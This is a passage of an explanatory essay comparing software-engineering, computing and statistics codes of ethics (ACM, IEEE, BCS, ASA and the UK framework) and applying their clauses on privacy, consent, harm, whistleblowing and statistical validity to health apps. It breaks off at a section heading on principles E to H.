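# Ethical principles for data science and software development, and how they apply to health apps

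## What codes of ethics for software and data work are

In a code of ethics, a profession or an organisation states how its members should act. Computing societies have written such codes since the 1960s, and statisticians' societies and governments have added their own for people who work with data. Most codes contain principles, which are general statements of what to respect or pursue, such as "respect privacy", and clauses, which are numbered, more specific obligations under a principle. The code that software engineers have had since 1999, for instance, has eight principles. One covers product quality, and under its clause 3.12 engineers should work to develop software that respects the privacy of the people it affects.

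The *Code of Ethics* of the IEEE Computer Society, the computing arm of an international association of engineers, explains its two layers in the preamble. Aspirations without details "can become high-sounding but empty", and details without aspirations become legalistic.

The purpose of these codes has changed over time. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues describe the earlier purpose in a paper on the 1992 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals. Associations wanted a code to help establish that they were a profession, or to help them discipline their members and so persuade the public to let them regulate themselves. ACM (2018) intends its current *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* mainly to inspire and guide, and additionally to serve as a basis for dealing with violations. It cautions that the code "is not an algorithm for solving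 ethical problems", and the 1999 code uses almost the same words. Both documents mostly give programmers considerations to weigh rather than answers, and much of the argument about these codes is over whether such considerations ever stop anyone from doing anything.

### Codes, laws, standards and company policies

A law binds everyone in its territory, and a court or regulator can punish whoever breaks it. A technical standard describes how to make or test a thing, ideally precisely enough that two people checking the same product will agree. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, for example, cover matters such as colour contrast and captions. According to the UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025), British public bodies must meet version 2.2 unless they have a specific exemption. A company policy binds employees because their employer can discipline them.

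A code of ethics usually has less force than any of these but covers more, including conduct that no statute mentions and no test detects. It binds people mainly because they joined the society that wrote it or agree with it. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* opens with an example from the 2018 code, in which a company sells a web-connected thermostat with no plan to deliver the security patches it will need. The sale may be legal, but it is unethical under the code.

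Both computing societies tell their members what to do when other rules conflict with ethics. ACM counts laws and employers' policies as "rules", and expects members to obey them unless they have a compelling ethical justification for doing otherwise. A member who thinks a rule is unethical should consider challenging it through existing channels before breaking it, and must accept responsibility for breaking it. The 1999 code has a similar exception for laws, in "exceptional circumstances". It also allows engineers to depart from technical standards for technical as well as ethical reasons.

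Baumer, Garcia and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating data science ethics into an undergraduate major*, defend the separation of ethics from law by noting that laws differ between places. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, enforceable since 2018, gives Europeans more protection for personal data online than Americans have, yet a data scientist's obligations to the people in a data set can hardly change at the border. That is a good reason to think the law is insufficient, but it leaves open whether a code of ethics supplies what the law lacks.

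Government frameworks are hard to place in this scheme. The British one is guidance, but parts of it restate legal duties, and it includes a reminder that central departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools.

### The people the codes address

The 1999 Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice defines software engineers broadly. They include anyone who helps to work out what a program has to do, to design and write it, to test or certify it, or to keep it working afterwards, and also anyone who teaches these things.

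Data scientists are harder to define. *Approaching Ethical Guidelines for Data Scientists* (Garczarek and Steuer, 2019) uses a list of activities from the statistician David Donoho, in which a data scientist gathers, prepares, explores, transforms, computes with and models data, and presents the results. At a company that makes a sleep tracker, a software engineer might build the app that stores a night's movements, while a data scientist builds the model that estimates sleep from those movements.

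Neither software work nor data work usually requires a licence. In most countries a doctor must by law have one to practise, but almost anyone may write an app and offer it to the public. Software and data work are generally unlicensed probably in part because licensing requires agreement on what the work includes and how people should be trained for it. Garczarek and Steuer found neither kind of agreement in data science. Some people regard the field as part of machine learning and others as part of statistics, and some practitioners are trained only in applying the methods. Software engineering came closer, though entry to it has stayed open. When Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson announced the 1999 code in the magazine Computer, they presented it as one step towards a proper profession, alongside the IEEE Computer Society's work on certification, and promised to collaborate with licensing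 bodies.

This limits what a code can do. A medical regulator can end a doctor's career, but a computing society can at most expel a member, who can still write software, and it has no power over developers who never joined. The societies still address their codes to non-members. ACM's code is for all computing professionals, including students, and anyone who uses computing technology "in an impactful way". The American Statistical Association's *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (2022) apply to everyone who does statistical work, whatever their job title or degree. The association counts developing and deploying algorithms as statistical work, so the guidelines may cover data scientists who do not consider themselves statisticians and do not know the guidelines apply to them.

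### A short timeline

ACM keeps an archive of its earlier codes, which begins with guidelines from 1966. The main dates are these:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1966 | ACM issues guidelines for professional conduct in information processing |
| 1972 | ACM adopts its first code of conduct |
| 1992 | ACM replaces it with a code of 24 "imperatives" |
| 1999 | ACM and the IEEE Computer Society announce a joint code for software engineers |
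| 2016 | The UK government publishes its Data Ethics Framework |
| 2018 | ACM revises its code for the first time since 1992 |
| 2022 | The American Statistical Association approves its revised guidelines |
| 2025 | In December the UK government reissues its framework, which now covers AI |

In 1992, ACM dropped rules that required particular technologies, because such rules go out of date, and replaced them with broad statements of aspiration, as its ethics committee recalls in *Making a Positive Impact* in Communications of the ACM. The society also stopped treating the monitoring of members as the code's primary function and turned to education. ACM therefore chose the generality that critics complain of deliberately, and its reason was sensible because equipment in the field changes every few years.

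The 1999 code begins with duties to the public, whereas an earlier version began with duties concerning the product. Gotterbarn and his co-authors say they rearranged the principles to match the order in which engineers should consider their obligations.

The British revision mostly expanded the earlier version. According to *Building trust in data and AI* (2025), the UK Government blog post that announced it, officials gathered feedback from more than 100 users across government. They added privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability to the older principles of fairness, accountability and transparency, and provided a self-assessment tool for teams to use alongside the text. They planned another version for the first half of 2026.

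### Data, algorithms and practices

Professional codes are one part of data ethics. Floridi and Taddeo (2016), in *What is Data Ethics?*, define data ethics as the branch of ethics that studies moral problems about data, algorithms and the corresponding practices, in order to find morally good solutions. They prefer the name to "computer ethics" because the older term focuses attention on the machine. They argue that the moral problems arise from what hardware does with software and data, rather than from the hardware itself.

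They divide the subject along three axes:

- **The ethics of data** concerns the collection and analysis of large data sets. One of its standard problems is re-identification, which means working out whom a data set describes after someone has removed the names. Another is harm to a whole group, which can happen even when nobody can pick out an individual member.
- **The ethics of algorithms** concerns the programs that analyse the data. It includes the question of who answers for a result that the designers neither foresaw nor wanted, and how to audit a program for discrimination.
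- **The ethics of practices** concerns the responsibilities of the people and organisations in charge. Professional codes belong here, and Floridi and Taddeo name consent, users' privacy and secondary use as the central issues.

They call these axes because most real problems, like points in a space, have a position on all three. For example, an app might use someone's typing to estimate whether they are depressed. The typing record may identify its owner even without a name attached. The estimate may be wrong, and someone must then take responsibility for it. The company must also decide whether to show the estimate to the user, keep it or sell it. A team that handles any one of these problems well can still do harm through the others.

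Floridi and Taddeo also describe two opposite ways a data project can fail. If its organisers neglect ethics, the public may reject it, as happened to care.data, the English health service's programme for pooling patients' records. If lawmakers overprotect individual rights in the wrong contexts, rigid rules may prevent society from benefiting from the data. The three axes help a team find its problems but include no method for avoiding both failures. On transparency, for example, Floridi and Taddeo concede that it is unclear what to disclose and to whom.

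### The four principles of biomedical ethics

Medicine has its own ethical tradition. In 1979 the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, and these became the dominant framework in medical ethics.

Respect for autonomy means letting people decide for themselves. *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* summarizes it as both leaving people's choices free from control by others and giving them information and making sure they understand it. Beneficence means doing good and preventing harm, which involves weighing an action's possible benefits against its possible harms. Non-maleficence means not inflicting harm. Justice means sharing benefits and burdens fairly.

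The Belmont Report, a US national commission's statement from the late 1970s on research with human subjects, treats beneficence and non-maleficence as one principle, and so has only three principles. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, Beauchamp and Childress separated them because ordinary morality makes the duty not to injure people stricter than the duty to help them. For example, most people would judge a company more severely for an app that hurts a healthy woman by telling her she is ill than for failing to help some users by never adding a feature that spots an irregular heartbeat. The principles can also conflict, and *Gain-of-Function Research* notes that Beauchamp and Childress then call for balancing them.

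Informed consent is the best-known practical consequence of respect for autonomy. It is permission that a person gives freely and with an understanding of what they are permitting, so a signature alone is not enough. Researchers must make the information accessible, check that participants have understood it and never use coercion, as *Ethical and Methodological Challenges in Research With Hard-to-Reach Groups* describes. Data protection law uses the same idea. The UK Government says that consent must be informed, freely given, specific and unambiguous, and that the data subject (the person the data describe) must have a straightforward way to withdraw it. Consent is seldom a valid basis for using people's data when they have no real alternative, as when they apply for a passport.

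Some terms in these codes come from data protection. Data minimisation means collecting and keeping no more personal data than the stated purpose needs. In an exercise from the British framework, a team lists each item of data, why the project needs it, and what would happen without it. Purpose limitation means using data only for the purpose that justified collecting them, unless the person agrees to another. Secondary use is use for something other than the original purpose, such as advertising or training a model. A sleep tracker needs a record of movement at night but has no evident need for the user's contacts, so under data minimisation it should not collect them. If the company later uses the movement records to choose which mattress advertisements to show, that is a secondary use, which purpose limitation forbids unless the user agrees to it. The ACM and American Statistical Association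 codes both include versions of these ideas.

### Health apps

A health app is software that people use outside clinical care and that records or infers something about a person's physical or mental health. Examples include menstrual cycle trackers, mood diaries, sleep monitors, and chatbots to which people describe their anxieties. A hospital's record system is not a health app, because clinicians use it as part of care.

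The word "infers" widens the category a good deal. A keyboard app that logs typing speed holds behavioural data (records of what a person does), and its maker may never have thought about health. Once the maker infers from those records that a user is probably depressed, the app is a health app under this definition, however the app store classifies it. That conclusion is inferred data, and it may describe something the user has never told anyone.

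Software engineers and data scientists make health apps, so the computing and statistical codes apply to their work. The apps also concern people's bodies and moods, which medical ethics has dealt with for longer. But different institutions support the two traditions. University researchers ordinarily have to submit their plans to an ethics board before they experiment on people, while a company ordinarily doesn't have to do this before it changes its app for half its users to see how they react.

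Data scientists at Facebook manipulated the news feeds of 689,003 users in an experiment on "emotional contagion", the spread of moods from one person to another. Baumer and colleagues judge that the company broke no law, because the users had agreed to terms of service that allowed "data analysis, testing, [and] research". Cornell University's ethics board gave its approval only after the data had been collected, so the approval covered the analysis but not the experiment. The users had consented by the usual standard of the software industry, but it is hard to see how they had by the medical standard, since few people who accept such terms could have understood that someone might try to alter their mood.

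Baumer and colleagues add that ethics boards have little authority over research on data that corporations collect. Health app makers are often in Facebook's position, but with more intimate data and no university partner whose board might ask questions. In many cases, they are also not covered by the privacy laws that apply to clinics.

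## What the software engineering and computing codes require

A computing society's code may be the only written ethical standard a health app's developers have accepted if no ethics board reviews the app and no clinical privacy law covers it. Two of these codes are detailed enough to use in practice. The Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice, which the IEEE Computer Society and ACM announced in 1999, has 80 clauses under eight principles. ACM's 2018 code, written for all computing professionals, has 25 numbered principles, and most of the specific obligations are in the guidance under them.

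### The eight principles of the 1999 code

Each principle in the IEEE Computer Society's text covers a relationship in which a software engineer has obligations.

| Principle | What engineers should do | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Act consistently with the public interest | 8 |
| Client and employer | Serve their best interests, consistently with the public interest | 9 |
| Product | Make products meet the highest professional standards possible | 15 |
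| Judgment | Keep their professional judgment honest and independent | 6 |
| Management | As managers, promote an ethical approach to building and maintaining software | 12 |
| Profession | Advance its integrity and reputation, consistently with the public interest | 13 |
| Colleagues | Treat them fairly and support them | 8 |
| Self | Keep learning, and promote an ethical approach to the work | 9 |

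Many of the clauses describe ordinary good engineering. For example, engineers should give realistic estimates of cost and schedule and say how uncertain those estimates are (clause 3.09).

The drafting task force moved "public" to the top, ahead of "product", which had been first and still has more clauses than any other principle. The task force's leaders wrote in Computer that the obligation to the public is the final arbiter in all decisions.

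The order matters because a product can be well engineered and still be bad for people. A cycle tracker may never crash and may match its specification exactly, but that specification may include sending every user's period dates to an advertising company. An engineer who puts the public first has to ask what happens to the users, even if the product works as specified. The wording of other duties also reflects this priority. Engineers should serve their employer, keep confidences and obey the law, but each of these duties has an exception or a condition that refers to the public interest.

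The task force put a short version of the code, containing only the eight principles, before the full one. Communications of the ACM's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved* warns against using the short version alone because engineers need the details for clear guidance in practice. Those details still leave room for judgment, because "as appropriate" qualifies the clauses under seven of the principles, and under the eighth engineers need only "endeavor" to comply.

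### Personal data and harm in the 1999 code

Clause 1.03 is the closest thing in the code to a test for release. An engineer should approve software only with a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets its specification, has passed suitable tests, and will not reduce people's privacy or quality of life or damage the environment. Having no reason to suspect a problem doesn't meet this standard, so an engineer would have to check what data a sleep tracker transmits before approving it. The privacy condition can't be meant literally, since anyone who lets an app record their sleep gives up a little privacy. Engineers have to read it as a ban on unjustified losses of privacy, but the clause gives no standard for deciding which losses are justified.

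Under clause 1.04, engineers should tell "appropriate persons or authorities" if they reasonably believe, even without proof, that software endangers or might endanger its users, other people or the environment.

Clauses 3.12 and 3.13 deal most directly with data. Under 3.12, engineers should respect the privacy of everyone their software affects, including people who don't use it. A mood diary, for example, may contain a good deal about a partner or colleague who never installed the app. Under 3.13, engineers should be careful to use only accurate data obtained by ethical and lawful means, and only in ways "properly authorized".

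That phrase could forbid much secondary use, but the clause doesn't specify whose authorisation counts. Clause 2.03 uses the same words about the property of an employer or client, and there it requires the employer's or client's consent. A company might read 3.13 in the same way and treat a manager's approval as enough, which would remove most of the protection for data subjects. This is a poor reading because the code puts the public interest first, but an engineer would have to argue the point. The 1999 code also has no rule on how much personal data a team may collect or how long it may keep them.

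Under clause 2.05, engineers should keep private any confidential information they gain at work, as long as this is consistent with the public interest and the law. This means developers should not gossip about users' records. The clause also protects the employer's secrets, but an employer cannot use it to hide a danger, because confidentiality must be consistent with the public interest and the law.

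Managers should not ask an engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code (clause 5.11), so a manager who orders a hidden data feed violates the code even if the engineer refuses to build it. Managers also should not punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project (5.12). Engineers have a duty to make sure that employers, clients and supervisors know about their commitment to the code (6.09). Doing this early makes it easier to refuse an improper request later, at least with a manager who takes the code seriously.

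### The four parts of the ACM code

The ACM code has four parts. Part 1 has seven general ethical principles, including avoiding harm, honesty, fairness and privacy. Part 2 has nine professional responsibilities, such as competence, peer review and security. Part 3 has seven principles for leaders. ACM counts anyone in a group with influence, educational responsibilities or managerial responsibilities as a leader, so a respected senior developer with no managerial title could qualify. Part 4 has two principles on compliance, which connect the code to ACM's power to discipline its members.

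Under 3.4, one of the code's stricter statements, it is ethically unacceptable to design or implement a process that deliberately or negligently violates the code, or that tends to enable others to violate it. A manager who sets up a release process in which nobody checks privacy may violate this principle, regardless of what the app does.

### Harm and risk in the ACM code

Principle 1.2 is "Avoid harm". ACM defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones, and includes the unjustified disclosure of information among its examples. Under this definition, a company that reveals a user's miscarriage has harmed her even if she doesn't lose a job or a relationship as a result.

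Under the ACM code, people's obligations depend on whether they intended the harm. If they did not, they should undo or mitigate it as far as possible, even if they meant well and were carrying out assigned duties. If harm is an intentional part of the system, they must ensure that it is ethically justified. In both cases they should minimise it. ACM's task force sharpened this distinction after some members objected that an earlier draft was incompatible with military and police work. It explained the change in *ACM Code of Ethics*, a Communications of the ACM article for the last round of consultation, which closed in February 2018.

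Principle 1.2 also includes a duty to analyse carefully the consequences of aggregating data and the emergent properties of systems, meaning behaviour that appears only when the parts work together. This matters for health apps because lists of bedtimes, locations and purchases may together show that someone is pregnant, even though each may reveal little on its own.

Principle 2.5 of the ACM code requires thorough evaluations of computer systems and their impacts, including possible risks. It calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If a team cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, it should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. A model that infers depression from typing could become less accurate once a new phone changes how people type, so a single evaluation before launch would not be enough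 to satisfy the principle over time.

The mention of machine learning is unusual. The task force generally avoided naming technologies so that the code would still apply to later ones, according to its article in Communications of the ACM. When members asked for something on algorithms that even their developers can't explain, the task force instead expanded Principle 1.3, on honesty, under which professionals should disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties.

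### Privacy, confidentiality and security in the ACM code

Under Principle 1.6, "Respect privacy", a team should collect only the minimum personal information that the system needs. It should define and enforce retention and disposal periods for that information and tell the data subjects what they are. It should not use information gathered for one purpose for another without the person's consent. It should also take special care when merging data sets, because merging can compromise the privacy protections that each had separately.

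The guidance also covers re-identification, accuracy, unauthorised access and the origin of data. People should be able to see what data a system collects and how its maker uses that data, and to obtain, correct and delete their own data.

Several of these requirements are definite. A company clearly breaches 1.6 if it keeps the records of deleted accounts because nobody decided when to erase them, or if it sells cycle dates to advertisers without asking. Other parts are looser. ACM sets no maximum retention period, so a company that announced a period of fifty years and kept to it would comply with the retention requirement. The amount of data that counts as the minimum depends on the system's purpose, which the company decides.

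The task force replaced wording about opting in or out with a general requirement of informed consent. Its article in Communications of the ACM argued that a long and practically unintelligible privacy policy is not enough, and that consent is ideally an active agreement about which data a company collects and how it uses them. The terms of service behind Facebook's "emotional contagion" experiment would not meet this standard. The task force also wrote a broad duty to let users remove their data, rather than naming the European "right to be forgotten", because that term was too closely tied to particular legislation.

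ACM illustrates the principle with a fictional case about health data. Quinn, a member of a medical research team, builds a tool that links anonymised genetic tests, anonymised clinical diagnoses and public social media posts. An ethics board has approved the study because the data are anonymous or public and everyone opted in. Quinn then finds a bug that merges some people's records. The team treats the bug as low priority, and Quinn proposes releasing the source code so that outsiders can look for more bugs.

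Peer review is normally good, and principle 2.4 includes it. But according to ACM's analysis, releasing the code in this case could amount to releasing the merged data, because others could use the code to identify people. The board's members may lack the technical knowledge to see this. Quinn should consult them before any release and consider giving reviewers the code only on request and under restrictions. The team also has to fix the bug, because principle 1.6 covers accuracy. The principles help in this case only if the person applying them already understands how re-identification happens.

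Under Principle 1.7, professionals should protect confidential information, such as trade secrets, client data and research data, unless it is evidence that someone has violated the law, an organisation's regulations or the code itself. Even then, they should disclose it only to appropriate authorities, after careful thought. A developer may therefore disclose internal documents that show a breach of Principle 1.6 even if the company has broken no law. This could matter a great deal for health apps, where the law often has gaps, but it is unclear which authority would be appropriate when nobody has broken a law.

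Principle 2.9, new in the 2018 code, is to "design and implement systems that are robustly and usably secure". Since threats change after release, ACM expects teams to plan for monitoring, patching and vulnerability reporting. They should also help ensure that people affected by a data breach are told promptly and clearly and get guidance on what to do. Security must be usable because protection doesn't work if people can't or won't use it. If an app asks for a long password every time someone wants to log a headache, many users will probably turn the password off.

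Where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option under principle 2.9 "may be to not implement the system". The principle sets no technical requirements, such as a type of encryption. Some members asked for a complete cybersecurity standard, but the task force judged that this belonged in a separate document.

### When duties conflict

Neither code is meant to work as an algorithm, so the 1999 task force offered questions for engineers to consider when duties conflict: who is affected by their work, whether they are treating people with respect, how a reasonably well-informed public would view the decision, how it will affect the least empowered, and whether it would be worthy of an ideal professional. The question about an informed public is especially useful for data, because it counts against any practice that works only as long as users don't find out about it.

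ACM asks professionals to consider the fundamental principles, with the public good as the "paramount consideration". When groups' interests conflict, principle 1.1 gives increased priority to the needs of the less advantaged. Both codes therefore rank the public above the employer, but neither ranks the other duties. Some ACM members complained during the consultation that "the public good" was too vague to mean anything.

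Another fictional case shows the ranking in use. A web host called Rogue Services shelters criminals who spread malicious software, and it refuses every request to stop. A team of security companies and government bodies writes a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to destroy the criminals' services. The worm deliberately harms Rogue and enters its systems without permission, which principle 2.8 ordinarily forbids. ACM nevertheless considers the worm acceptable because it serves the public good and other approaches have failed, though its developers must add precautions to protect Rogue's honest customers. In most conflicts, the public good favors one side less clearly. For example, a company that wants to give users' sleep records to researchers and the users who object can both appeal to the public good.

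The ACM code's choice of verbs also affects how it handles conflicts between principles. The third draft used "should" 76 times and "must" only three times. The task force explained in Communications of the ACM that if a professional "must" follow two principles but can follow only one, that person violates the code even when the decision is justified. With "should", the professional can yield on one principle and explain why. This is a sensible way to avoid contradictions, but a company that never weighed the principles can also use it as an excuse.

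One requirement in that draft was that professionals "must always support" the public good, a sentence ACM (2017) had added when it revised the second draft. The adopted code has no such requirement. Its preamble still calls the public good the primary consideration, but says professionals "should" support it. The code now uses "must" for obeying existing rules (including an employer's policies), accepting responsibility for breaking them, reporting major risks and admitting a lack of expertise. The duty that is supposed to outrank the others is therefore worded more weakly than the duty to follow company policy, although the duty to follow policy has an exception for compelling ethical reasons.

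### Reporting risks and blowing the whistle

Both codes require people to speak up about danger and allow whistleblowing, which means taking a concern outside the normal chain of command.

The 1999 code sets out a rough sequence of steps for reporting problems. Engineers should document significant issues of social concern and report them to the employer or client (clause 2.07). If they detect a significant violation of the code, they should raise it with the people involved, unless doing so would be impossible, counterproductive or dangerous (6.12). If it clearly would be, they should report the violation to appropriate authorities (6.13).

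The sequence has a gap when consultation changes nothing. Suppose an engineer tells a manager that a fertility app is leaking data, and the manager listens but does nothing. Consultation was possible and safe, so clause 6.13 applies only if the engineer can argue that it was counterproductive, which is a stretch. Clause 1.04 may fill the gap, because it lets engineers disclose a danger to authorities without consulting anyone first, but a company could dispute that a leak of cycle dates is dangerous.

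Principle 1.2 of the ACM code requires professionals to report signs that a system could hurt someone. If their leaders then fail to reduce the danger, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, though that decision is left to the professional's judgment. ACM adds that capricious or misguided reports can also do harm, so professionals should assess the situation carefully before reporting.

A developer can lose a job over that judgment, and the older code offers better protection. Under its clause 5.12, managers should not punish people for expressing ethical concerns. ACM's code has no equivalent. Under its principle 3.4, leaders should reward compliance with policies that reflect the code, but that is less useful to a developer whom a manager has removed from a project.

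### The IEEE and BCS codes

IEEE, the parent organisation of the IEEE Computer Society, has a much shorter code of ten commitments for engineers of all kinds. In the first, members agree to hold the public's safety, health and welfare paramount, to protect the privacy of others, and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment. They also agree not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. The wording on privacy is only five words long and doesn't cover consent, secondary use or retention, such as whether a developer should keep a user's records for another year.

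IEEE runs a confidential reporting line for concerns about people who act on its behalf, so a member worried about an employer's app would have to raise the concern elsewhere. IEEE forbids retaliation against anyone who uses the line in good faith.

BCS, the British society for computing professionals, has a code with four headings: public interest, professional competence and integrity, duty to "relevant authority" (normally an employer or client), and duty to the profession. BCS (2022) requires members to "have due regard" for public health, privacy, security and wellbeing, and for the legitimate rights of anyone their work might affect. This is weaker than IEEE's "paramount". Public interest comes first on the list, but BCS does not state that it overrides the other duties.

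When a member disagrees with an employer, BCS expects the member to point out the likely risks and consequences of following the employer's instructions, but it provides no further step if the employer goes ahead. Members may disclose confidential information only with the employer's permission or where legislation requires it. The 1999 code makes an exception for the public interest, and ACM's makes one for evidence of wrongdoing, but the BCS code has neither.

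BCS is nevertheless stricter in other ways. Its members must notify BCS immediately if they learn that another member has breached the code, whereas ACM's members "should consider" reporting violations. BCS members also have a responsibility to support good-faith whistleblowers to whom they owe a duty of care, and leaders should try to ensure that nobody suffers for raising concerns. But the code governs individuals' conduct and explicitly excludes "the nature of the business", so it gives a member little basis for a complaint against a health app company whose whole business is lawfully selling its users' data.

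### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

None of the four codes appears to have changed in 2025 or 2026. The IEEE Computer Society still publishes the 1999 text, which predates the smartphone. An online catalogue of professional codes, updated in April 2026, lists the 2018 version of ACM's code.

IEEE last revised its code in June 2020, when it added the words on privacy. Under IEEE's rules, the members' magazine must publish any proposed change at least three months before the board's final decision, so an unannounced revision is unlikely. The IEEE Standards Association's slides, *Participant Behavior* (January 2026), summarise the code in terms that match the 2020 text.

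BCS approved the current version of its code in June 2022, and the clauses on its website were the same in September 2026. BCS is more likely than the other societies to change its code, because its working group reviews the code every year and recommends amendments. The Institution of Civil Engineers, which represents an older field, already overhauled its code in April 2026 and gave the rise of AI as one of the reasons (ICE, 2026).

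## What guidelines for statistics and data science add

The computing codes mostly concern systems that people build and run. Data scientists also draw conclusions about people, and these can be wrong or harmful even if the software works perfectly. For example, a sleep app may record a user's movements correctly, but its maker may still wrongly tell her that she sleeps badly. Guidelines for statisticians and data scientists are more useful here.

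### Problems that come from the data

An inference is valid if the data and the method support it. Under the ACM code, professionals should evaluate their systems and disclose the limitations, but the code has no guidance on telling a sound statistical conclusion from one that arose by chance. Garczarek and Steuer see a particular danger in software that sorts people into groups, because it judges each person by how other members of the group behaved, which they compare to prejudice. In their view, the judgment is biased whenever the measured characteristics merely correlate with the trait being judged, even if the data represent the population well. One of their examples is COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk much more often than white defendants.

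Their rule seems too strict for some purposes. A typing pattern that merely accompanies depression could justify offering someone a questionnaire, as long as the app's makers know the pattern's error rate, but it would not justify telling them that they are ill.

ACM's principle 1.6 covers permission to reuse data, but analysts also need to know what the data mean. The UK Government's *Data Ethics Framework* (2020) warned them that a field in a database may not represent what its name indicates. In a cycle tracker, a day with no recorded pain might be a painless day or a day on which the user never opened the app. The difference hardly matters for sending reminders, but a researcher who later counts every blank day as painless will underestimate how common pain is.

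Linkage, which means joining records about the same people from different data sets, can do a lot of good. Garczarek and Steuer's article describes a Danish example. In July 2018 it emerged that some batches of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, contained a contaminant that might cause cancer. Researchers used linked data from four official registries, and by September they had published an assessment of 5,150 patients, which found no marked short-term increase in cancer risk. Registry officials linked the records and removed identifying details before the scientists received any data. An app company that buys location records and joins them to its users' sleep data can link data in a similar way, but usually no separate body does the linking.

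Removing names also does not guarantee lasting anonymity. Garczarek and Steuer call non-identifiability "a moving target" because other databases keep growing, which creates new ways to identify people. They recommend following the example of a database of intensive-care patients, whose users must agree to act immediately if they discover a way to identify anyone.

Consent and anonymity protect individuals, so they do little to prevent harm to groups. Garczarek and Steuer describe an Austrian plan to sort unemployed people by their chances of finding work and to spend less on those with the worst chances. Age and nationality reportedly made a low rating more likely. Older jobseekers could lose out under such a plan even if nobody misused their personal records.

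### The American Statistical Association's guidelines

The American Statistical Association (ASA) adopted its first ethical guidelines in the mid-1990s and first revised them in 2016. The 2022 version has 60 items under eight principles, and 12 more for organisations. According to Amstat News' *Everything You Need to Know About ASA Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (2023), the working group replaced "statistician" with "statistical practitioner" and rewrote items to fit data not collected through a designed survey or experiment. Most health app data are of this kind, because users choose what to record and when.

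Principle A concerns professional integrity and accountability. The American Statistical Association expects practitioners to turn down work that they are unqualified to do or would not want their peers to review. They should resist pressure to decide a result in advance, and should not knowingly exploit vulnerable populations or create unfair outcomes. They should follow laws and policies unless they have a compelling ethical justification not to, which is almost the same exception as in the ACM code.

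### Principle B: integrity of data and methods

Under principle B of the American Statistical Association's guidelines, practitioners look for flaws in their data and methods, reduce them, and explain how the flaws could affect the conclusions. The principle has seven items. Among other things, practitioners should disclose the sources of their data, any known biases, how they handled missing values, their assumptions and possible sources of error. An analyst working with the cycle tracker's blank days would have to tell readers whether she counted them as painless or left them out.

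Practitioners should also separate the analyses they planned from those they thought of later, and disclose when they have made multiple comparisons, because each additional comparison makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a company tests whether a new feature affects sleep, using 20 independent measures, and accepts any result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. If the feature does nothing, the probability that at least one measure will still show an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company could then advertise that measure, using accurate numbers to make a false claim. An analyst who follows principle B reports all 20 comparisons and any correction for them, such as a stricter threshold. Neither of the two main computing codes has a comparable rule.

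Under the guidelines, practitioners should also share data for peer review and replication where allowed, while respecting the expectations of the people who contributed it. They should promptly correct substantive errors they discover after publication or release. They should explore how differences between groups of people affect the results. For example, a model that estimates mood from typing might work well for students but badly for people with arthritis.

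One item covers models that repeatedly inform or make decisions. Developers should plan to check these models' assumptions and performance over time, and should consider in advance how to handle a model's failure and retirement. Garczarek and Steuer had criticised the 2018 guidelines for omitting the problems that arise when organisations turn statistical results into automatic decisions. The newer item fills part of that gap, but it does not require that a person be able to overrule the model.

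Principle A requires valid and relevant methods, so a company cannot excuse a poor method with warnings, even though much of principle B is about disclosure. The guidelines' qualifiers are a bigger weakness. Practitioners need to examine group differences only "when feasible and relevant" and to monitor a model only "as needed", so an employer in a hurry may decide that very little of this work is needed.

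### Principles C and D: stakeholders and data subjects

Principle C covers stakeholders, meaning everyone who funds, contributes to, uses or is affected by statistical work. Practitioners should not mislead any of them, even under pressure from an employer. If interests conflict, scientific integrity and the guidelines come first. A sleep app's owner and its users are both stakeholders, and principle C does not rank the users higher, although both computing codes put the public above the employer.

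Principle D has 11 items on research subjects, data subjects and other people whom the work directly affects. The American Statistical Association expects practitioners to know when their work requires ethical review. It also expects them to use data only as the data subjects' consent permits, which applies to secondary uses, repurposing, sharing and linking. A user who agreed to let a company study her sleep has therefore not agreed to let it link her sleep records to her purchases.

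This rule applies only where consent is "applicable". Where consent is not required, practitioners need only consider the data subjects' interests and welfare. That duty is much weaker, and the difference could matter a good deal for public posts, or in places where the law lets a company analyse its own records without consent.

The item on data minimisation covers using data as well as collecting them. Even if a company already holds ten years of mood diaries, an analyst who needs only last year's entries should not use the rest. When sharing data without names, she should try to minimise the risk of re-identification and explain how removing details has affected accuracy. Practitioners should also know where the data came from and what restrictions apply.

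Practitioners should consider how their work could harm groups or change how the public sees them, and look for ways to reduce the damage, including in how they present results. Under this item, an analyst who found lower mood scores among the users in one immigrant community should think about how newspapers might report the finding, but the item doesn't specify whether she should publish it.

Under another item in the ASA's guidelines, practitioners should know the legal limits of any assurance of privacy or confidentiality. They should not promise more protection than the law gives, or assume that a protection applies when it may not. This is especially relevant to health apps, because a user may reasonably think that an app that holds her medical history has the same duties as her doctor. A data scientist who tells users that their records have the legal protection of medical records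 breaches this item if that is untrue. ACM's principle on honesty would already forbid a deliberate lie, but the ASA's item also covers someone who never checked whether the claim was true. However, lawyers and marketing staff probably write most of the promises that users see, and few of them will think of themselves as statistical practitioners.

A little evidence suggests that practitioners find principle D useful. At a webinar in 2022, Nancy Potok, a former chief statistician of the United States, said it had provided the guidance needed on sensitive questions for minors in a national survey of crime victims, according to Amstat News. But the association organised the webinar to promote the guidelines, so it was unlikely to feature a case in which they had failed.

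### Principles E to H: teams, leaders and misconduct

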